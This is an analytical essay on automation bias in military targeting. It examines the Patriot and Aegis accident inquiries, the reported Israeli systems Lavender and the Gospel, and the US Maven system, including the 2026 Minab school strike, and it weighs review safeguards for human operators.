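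Rewards for accuracy have a clearer effect. In one of their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. A headquarters would find this hard to copy, because it often never learns which approvals were mistakes. Incentives could also do harm if they applied to only one kind of error. An officer who would lose her post for one bad strike but face no penalty for missing ten launchers has good reason to reject almost every target the system recommends.

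### Rules for a targeting staff

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown's CSET, recommends that organisations set qualification standards for users, keep their system designs consistent and tell experienced users about any changes, and regularly review their policies as the technology develops. These recommendations are informed judgements based on case studies of accidents, and no experiment has tested them.

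A new warning on a screen is a poor substitute for qualified users, as one of the cases shows. In December 2023, the carmaker Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. The update included no training, and drivers could ignore the instructions and some of the safety features. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

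For its hypothetical Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide, The Cove proposes five procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag a recommendation if its training data are suspect or the developers have recently updated the model. The strike can go ahead, but with more documentation.
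- A second officer must approve high-risk strikes, within a maximum delay.
- The legal officer asks five set questions.
- After a strike, the unit records which model it used, how confident the model was and what the staff verified.

Most of CSET's measures take effect before an operation, and most of the Australian ones take effect during it, so a force could adopt both. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita leave time pressure out of their study, whereas time pressure is the commander's whole problem in the Australian scenario. But a commander who has not been qualified on the system will learn little from hearing its name and score read aloud. The flags are more promising because they single out the recommendations that most need checking. The second officer helps only if he examines the evidence himself. The Cove offers all five as examples for discussion and does not report a trial of any.

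Neither proposal includes planted errors, a minimum review time or a limit on approvals per person. A force could add these to other safeguards, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Gives reviewers time to open the evidence | They wait for the clock without looking |
| Limit on approvals per person | Reduces workload and routine | The force lacks enough trained reviewers |
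| Independent second source | Exposes errors that the first source cannot | The second source repeats the first |
| Seeded test cases | Measure how many errors reviewers catch | Nobody removes a planted target before the strike |
| Logs | Show what reviewers opened, and for how long | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Written conditions for not using the system | Keep it out of places where it fails | Staff do not notice that conditions have changed |

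The best evidence concerns decision time. Romeo and Conti cite Cao and colleagues (2023), who tested 40 people and found that the AI's suggestion more strongly influenced those with less time to make their final decision. The effect was weaker on a spatial reasoning task. No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how the other safeguards affect a targeting staff.

Seeded test cases would help a force collect that evidence itself. A supervisor slips known errors into the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. The supervisor also has to count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every error.

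A written rule doesn't depend on an officer staying alert. If a classifier performs badly in towns, the headquarters can forbid staff to nominate urban targets from the classifier's output until someone has tested it there, so that reviewers don't have to resist its recommendations repeatedly each day.

### What better checking costs

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. One staff spends 30 seconds on each, catches 10 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects nine correct ones. Another spends six minutes on each, catches 60 and mistakenly rejects 45. A third has learned to distrust the system and rejects 60 per cent of its recommendations roughly at random.

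| | Quick review | Careful review | General distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 9 | 45 | 540 |
| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct targets approved | 891 | 855 | 360 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.2% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Hours spent | 8 | 100 | 8 |

The careful staff and the distrustful staff catch the same number of errors, but only the careful staff make the target list more accurate. The targets that the distrustful staff approve are wrong exactly as often as the system's original recommendations.

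Careful review takes about 92 more hours than quick review and loses 36 more correct targets, but it prevents 50 wrong strikes. That is nearly two extra hours for each wrong strike prevented, which seems a small delay for a headquarters that approves attacks on fixed buildings over several weeks.

The objection is that slower review can also lead to deaths. Suppose all the correct targets are rocket launchers, and 5 per cent of those the careful staff approve drive away during the longer review. About 43 launchers then escape, in addition to the 36 that the staff wrongly reject. If each wrong strike would have killed three civilians, careful review saves 150 people. It is clearly better if each of the 79 extra launchers that survive goes on to kill one person, but if each kills two, the 158 deaths slightly outnumber the lives saved.

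The objection is sound for some targets. The calculation can help a headquarters decide how many reviewers it needs and how long reviews should take, but the duty to verify applies to each attack, so the calculation cannot justify attacking a house when the staff doubt that it is a military objective.

A better approach is to spend more time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the staff know that the system does badly in towns, and that 200 urban recommendations contain 70 of the 100 errors. They review those for six minutes each and the other 800, such as launchers in open desert, for 30 seconds each. At the same catch rates as before, they find 45 errors in about 27 hours. That is three-quarters of the errors they would find by reviewing every recommendation carefully, in roughly a quarter of the time. The staff can only sort the list this way if someone has measured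 where the system fails.

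## Accident investigations of the Patriot and Aegis systems

Accident investigators can study people who believed an attack was seconds away, a situation that experiments can only imitate. Unusually detailed inquiries have examined two American air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground, and Aegis does so from warships. Both apply rules that people wrote in advance and can fire without human input if their users allow it.

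### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the air force's board of inquiry.

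The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The system classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. Its programmers had made the criteria for anti-radiation missiles broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, so a descending Tornado also met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

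The Tornado also did not reply to an identification signal, which made it seem more likely to be hostile. In an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, a battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, had passed a check on the ground, but the board concluded that it had a fault in flight, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure might have disabled both modes.

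The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on Iraqi weapons or on spotting false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

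Two similar incidents followed in the same war. In one, a Patriot battery classified an American fighter as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the other, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, because the system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and almost certainly stopped them all. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the nine missiles and the two aircraft were Patriot's only targets, it fired at about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet nearly one in five of its targets was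 friendly. That share was so high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which is the base-rate problem again.

### What the crew decided and what others had decided

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on the symbol more than its reliability warranted, which fits the definition of automation bias. But they had no good way to find out how unreliable it was. Other people had written the broad criteria, approved the rules of engagement, designed the training and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment.

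The people in charge also had reason to know that a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. It is strong evidence only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery commander who knew about the exercises might have told the crew to seek other evidence, though in this case they would still have had only a minute to find it.

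The choice of Patriot's operating mode is separate from the crew's decisions. In their 2024 paper for CSET, Kahn and colleagues explain that in automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to order each shot. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic mode the default. An officer who selects automatic mode accepts the system's classifications before seeing any of them, which may be sensible when dozens of missiles are about to arrive.

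Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This is consistent with the British board's account of the Tornado incident, in which the Patriot crew had to decide whether to engage and so had the formal power to refuse. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has argued that a semi-automatic system is in effect fully automatic if its users are inadequately trained.

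The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. It considered this protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. However, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire. More control would have helped them only if they had also had better information, so the Board's call for better links between air-defence systems is at least as important.

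### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had recorded its radar tracks and many of the operators' actions on tape, so the investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

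| | Aegis recordings | What some of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | A Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near the time of firing | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

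The misidentification probably began with a real signal from the wrong aircraft. An operator checked the contact's IFF with a separate device, which he had set to cover the area around Bandar Abbas. The device did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. It briefly showed the Mode II code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14. The main Aegis system never associated that code with the airliner.

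The crew had already labelled the contact "unknown – assumed enemy" under a standing procedure. One of them then entered the mistaken identification into the computer, tagging the contact as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Anyone who looked up could see a display that seemed to confirm what they had heard. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, concluded that entering the F-14 label had turned it into an authoritative identification.

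The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screen could not show altitude as it changed, but small displays at the operators' consoles could. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the sailor responsible for tactical information reported, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are certain of what is happening misperceive or reject information that does not fit.

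A mix-up between track numbers may also have contributed. The *Vincennes* had first reported the airliner as track 4474, then changed its number to 4131. Two minutes before firing, one operator looked up 4474 for five seconds, but that number now belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered a similar speed, but a single five-second look cannot account for all their errors.

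Yet two minutes before the missiles hit, someone in the same room radioed a warning to an "Iranian fighter" that gave the airliner's correct course, speed and altitude. One officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought it was a civilian flight and remembered telling an officer, who did not recall hearing them.

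The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But these figures cover only aircraft that had seemed worth challenging, so they understate the base rate of airliners in all traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one nearby control centre in a single week that July.

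### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Commentators have cited the *Vincennes* as an example both of deferring to a computer and of rejecting its output. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

The Navy's evidence does not support this version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. The Mode III signal was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the contact was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode. The only explicit identities in the system were the two the crew had entered, and both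 were wrong.

Kahn and colleagues' claim apparently comes from their 2024 paper, which relies on a 2018 essay in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. In the 2024 paper, they also write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but add more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". That wording is closer to the evidence. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and several people overlooked or misread the data, but the crew did not receive an identification that they could have rejected.

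The case includes one plausible instance of automation bias, when the operator accepted the Mode II reading without noticing where his device was pointing. After that, the crew deferred mostly to other people. The captain did not normally use his own small display and relied on his chief air-warfare adviser. The adviser had the correct altitude on a console directly in front of him but passed on what more junior sailors were shouting. He later told investigators that data meant nothing to him at that moment "because I reacted to people".

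Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist believed the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering, and an attacker could have hit the ship from the aircraft's true altitude.

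### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

Kahn and colleagues (2024) use the two systems to compare military organisations. They argue that the Army taught Patriot crews to favour the machine, while the Navy taught Aegis crews to favour human judgement.

| | Patriot, Army | Aegis, Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement by default | Several qualified sailors help identify a contact |
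| Attitude taught | Trust the system | Expect parts of it to fail |
| Criticism of training | Rote drills, little practice with false alarms | Preparation did not prevent errors under extreme stress |
| Fatal error | Crew accepted a wrong classification | Crew created a wrong identification and misreported correct data |

The contrast is useful, but the evidence for it is uneven. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, and may partly reflect lessons from it. The two services' tasks also differed, since a Patriot crew expecting ballistic missiles had to react faster than a ship's crew watching an aircraft approach for seven minutes.

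The services also shared a dangerous default. The 1991 manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty, but told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. Patriot treated the silent Tornado in much the same way. Teaching operators to distrust the equipment may not prevent a mistaken shot if they must still follow such a rule.

More people do not always provide more checks. Before the *Vincennes* reached the Gulf, Captain Rogers moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him as a trusted adviser. This left the air-warfare team under a less experienced officer who had not completed the formal qualification. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the information reaching the captain. The adviser was also handling radio messages to headquarters, and the ship's internal voice circuit had so many users that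 it was hard to pass information over it.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software contributes to accidents when contractors settle its design before its users can comment. One of its examples is a Patriot failure in 1991, when an Iraqi missile hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's software lost precision if it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they gave the correction low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running that long.

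This explanation fits parts of both later accidents. Contractors and officials had approved Patriot classification criteria that were too broad for Iraq, and an Aegis design in which the captain's main screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe found that Aegis had performed as designed, but he recommended examining ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on that screen. Better design might have made the crew's mistakes less likely, although the adviser's console showed the correct altitude and he did not look at it.

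### What inquiries can and cannot show

Inquiries are good at establishing the sequence of events. The Aegis tapes show second by second where the airliner was, and the British board could work out why Patriot classified the Tornado as it did. Investigators can also examine the actual training, rules and displays, which researchers would have to invent for a laboratory experiment.

Investigators had limited evidence of what people were looking at. The *Vincennes* tapes did not record what Captain Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their consoles, so the investigators had to rely on interviews. These began three days after the accident, when the crew already knew they had killed civilians. The Defense Science Board warned that it often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and much of its evidence remains classified.

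Accident inquiries also cannot measure how often crews defer to the system. Suppose one crew accepts half of all false alarms and another accepts one in 500. Each eventually shoots down a friendly aircraft after one minute of inadequate checking. The two accident reports could be almost identical, even though the first crew accepts false alarms 250 times as often. To measure the difference, investigators would need records of the false alarms that each crew caught, but forces seldom investigate when there is no accident.

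Hindsight makes it even less certain that the Patriot crew showed automation bias. If the symbol on their display had represented a real missile, the same actions would have saved their battery, and nobody would have called them biased. To apply the term fairly, an investigator has to judge the crew's reliance on the symbol without considering that it turned out to be wrong.

Crist and Crowe judged the same evidence differently. Crist formally censured the air-warfare adviser for failing to verify what he told the captain. Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but did not find the adviser culpable. He recommended cancelling the censure, and the secretary of defense ordered its withdrawal. Crist and Crowe, like Fogarty, belonged to the armed forces whose conduct they were judging, which may have affected how they divided responsibility among the crew, their commanders and Iran.

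### From written rules to machine learning

The British board could read Patriot's criteria, see that the Tornado met them and recommend narrower ones. A machine-learning classifier has no written criteria to inspect. If it mistook a Tornado for a missile, investigators could test it on similar flights and perhaps find a pattern, but they might never establish exactly why it failed. After retraining it, developers would have to test it again for new errors in other cases.

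The problems around the software carry over more directly. A classifier trained on targets from all over the world may suit a particular war as badly as Patriot's generic criteria did. It can also treat missing information as suspicious, for instance by raising a man's threat score when he switches off his phone. An analyst's guess in a shared database can look as authoritative as the F-14 tag did on the *Vincennes*.

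The Patriot and Aegis crews were under extreme time pressure and thought that waiting could get them killed, whereas a staff considering a strike on a house often has hours or days. The crews' deference to their systems is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when they have time to check.

Air-defence errors are also easier to discover. If a crew shoots down an airliner, people learn of the mistake within hours, and the radar track shows what the aircraft was. But a strike on a man whom software wrongly listed as a fighter may never lead to an inquiry.

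## Reports from Gaza, Iraq and Iran

Most of the public evidence about targeting software in recent wars comes from journalists, unnamed officials and statements by the armed forces. Neither Israel nor the United States has published anything like the *Vincennes* recordings for a strike whose target such software helped to select. The accounts from Gaza, Iraq and Iran therefore need to be separated into what named officials or documents confirm, what people say anonymously, and what the armed forces say in response.

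### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military acknowledges that it uses software to produce targets. One program, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to analysts. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that in the war of May 2021 the system produced 100 targets a day, half of which the military attacked. Before that, analysts had found about 50 a year in Gaza. Kochavi's wartime figures may be too high. They imply that Israel struck about 550 of the Gospel's targets in the 11-day war, but according to another account, the program produced only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an article from the London defence institute RUSI, expresses doubt that the program is as sophisticated and autonomous as reports suggest.

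In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system for identifying human targets, in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet. He had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender looked for characteristics shared with known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 names. The system's data also included some civil defence workers, which could have led it to classify rescuers as fighters.

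According to the officers, the military checked a sample of the list, found it about 90 per cent accurate and approved Lavender for wide use. After that, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. They typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one of the officers, who said he did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human".

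The six officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. They had reason to know how the system worked, and several described the same practice, but their accounts cannot establish how every unit worked throughout the war.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that none of its AI systems identifies militants or predicts who might be one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, adds that the military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase of work on a target, and that people later corroborate the intelligence while legal advisers review the facts and the lawfulness of the attack.

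Parts of the two accounts could both be true, because a directive can require an independent examination even if officers under pressure confirm only that the target is a man. But a system that scores people by their resemblance to militants predicts who is a militant, so either the officers or the military must be wrong on that point.

In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers had argued since before the war about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. The military replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The report is evidence that some people inside the military shared outsiders' worries. Nobody has published the error rate of the targets that reviewers approved, or the number of strikes that began with a name from Lavender.

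### Individual bias or an ordered policy

Twenty seconds is too short to read an intelligence file, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone why an officer stopped there. She may have trusted the targeting system too much when she was supposed to check the file, or her superiors may have known that about one name in ten was wrong and told her to go ahead.

The +972 account mostly describes a policy that officers were ordered to follow. The officers said the military measured the error rate, accepted it and dropped the requirement to look at the evidence. One source defended this, saying that for a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error". An officer who followed such an order could have known how reliable Lavender was and still have approved many wrong names.

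There is also a hint of something closer to automation bias. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., who said that the officers did checks "at first". If they gradually stopped because the system seemed to work, that resembles the complacency that psychologists have found in the laboratory. A change in their orders could have caused the same decline, and the published testimony is not enough to tell which happened.

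The reported check would have caught few errors even if an officer had carried it out perfectly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people on the list are not militants, and that two of those 10 are women. Confirming that each target is male removes the two women and leaves eight wrong names among 98. This raises the list's accuracy from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses the reports about Lavender to divide such targeting into three stages. Legal qualification determines which kinds of people the force may attack, classification determines whether a particular man is one of them, and identification or location determines whether he is the person in the house. Checking the target's sex helps a little with the second and third stages but not with the first.

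If the reports are right, the short reviews were also a staffing choice. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers working 60 hours a week could finish in roughly two weeks. Ten minutes may still be too short for a difficult case, and the list kept changing, but the force could have assigned more reviewers to allow longer reviews.

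The sampled accuracy is also less certain than it sounds. If it means that 90 per cent of the people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Nobody has published the size of the sample. If it was 100 people, the number of wrong names could plausibly have been between about 2,000 and 6,500. And if the military's own analysts judged the sample, the score measured only how often the system agreed with them.

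The remedy depends on whether the cause was bias or policy. Training and better displays might help an officer who trusts the system too much. They would not help one whose orders tell her not to check, because the orders themselves would have to change.

Knowing the error rate also affects who is responsible. An officer with automation bias sincerely believes that the man targeted is a fighter. A senior commander who approves a list knowing that a tenth of it is wrong cannot claim the same mistaken belief about the whole list, and would have to argue that a one in ten chance of error is acceptable for each person on it. The duty to verify targets counts against that argument, because it was feasible to open each person's file.

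### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven and the Maven Smart System are related American products. Project Maven's algorithms search satellite images, video and radar data for objects such as vehicles. Staff use such results on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and supports work from choosing targets to passing on orders. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets.

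Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, said AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a team of about 20 people using Maven had outperformed the cell of 2,000 that worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2025 he said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

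Whitworth made these claims under his own name, which makes them firmer than anonymous ones, but he ran the agency responsible for the algorithms. His figures describe output and do not include how many of the decisions were right. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later repeated. In these data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon has since expanded the system and connected language models to it, so these figures are poor evidence of how it performed in 2026.

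It is also unclear what the tests counted. If each test had offered only two answers, a score below 30 per cent would have been worse than chance, so the testers probably asked for something harder, such as the right label out of many. A score for recognising objects in pictures also doesn't measure the accuracy of the rest of the platform. Maven could label every building in an image correctly while its database still listed one as a barracks ten years after the barracks had closed.

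### The 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft bombed more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said publicly that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. It was unusual for a named official to connect AI with particular strikes.

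One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student. His family told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, that he was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. The Pentagon later accepted that the night's strikes had killed one civilian and sent al-Rawi's brother a letter of condolence dated January 2025.

Airwars and The Independent asked Centcom whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. An expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said the second answer raised "every red flag I can think of".

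The first answer has little value given the second. If Centcom kept no record of which targets the algorithms had helped find, its investigators would see no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it. Moore also seems to have been describing all of that night's strikes, since her figure of more than 85 matches the number of targets the Pentagon announced.

But this does not prove that an algorithm caused al-Rawi's death. The software may only have drawn attention to an area that analysts then studied for days. The car may also have been a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander nobody saw. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not cover the technology used to choose targets, so the same uncertainty probably applies to other strikes.

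### The school in Minab

The United States relied much more heavily on Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Cooper confirmed they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Senior officials said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

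Reports differ on the language model Claude's role in targeting. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. The reports may differ partly in wording, because an officer could turn a "point of interest" into a target with very little further work.

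On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the compound. Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

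By mid-March, American officials had told several newspapers that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike in Iran and pointed to outdated targeting data. They told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account from other unnamed sources. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images of the compound, according to a summary in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

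Later reports described older failures. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Imagery from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the officials' images were older than reported or people overlooked the signs.

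In July, three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The school was a fixed building that had been in the database for years, so nothing about the target itself prevented a careful check. The time pressure came from the order to strike so many places on the first day.

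The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that staff entered the school's site into Maven with its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had reduced Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

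The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries in a database are out of date. If software flags 16 of them and nothing else, 4 of the remaining 984 are out of date, or about 0.4 per cent. If the software doesn't check for old data, it flags none of them, and 2 per cent of the entries it passes are out of date. Staff who believe they have the first software but have the second will underestimate the risk about fivefold. They can avoid this mistake only if someone tells them what the software does not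 check.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Staff now have more reason to trust a target that Maven has not flagged, but how much more depends on how many errors the function misses, and no figure is public.

These accounts attribute the mistake to both people and software, and both explanations can be true. People failed to update the entry, and others apparently relied on the software to catch the error. But there is no public proof that Maven nominated the school. Bloomberg reported that the site was already a potential target when staff entered it, so the software may have ranked an existing mistake highly rather than found the target itself. That account comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished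 inquiry, and nobody has released a log showing what Maven displayed or what an officer did next.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*, the mission also concluded that the failure to update and verify the information "went beyond negligence", because American forces had acted despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A prosecutor would have to prove what particular people knew, and the warnings CNN described could be important evidence if they reached the officers who approved the target.

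Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the internal report had been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report by early December.

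### Harm from the number of targets

Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers behind the experiments on Israeli personnel, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that targeting software may do more harm by increasing the number of attacks than through the mistakes officers make when they trust it. The software lets a force find far more targets than before, and the additional attacks could do this greater harm even if officers check every target properly and each attack is lawful.

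The argument works because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. An attack that will probably kill two civilians may be lawful if the target is important enough. The rule sets no limit on how many such attacks a force may carry out, so a thousand of them could all be lawful and together kill 2,000 civilians.

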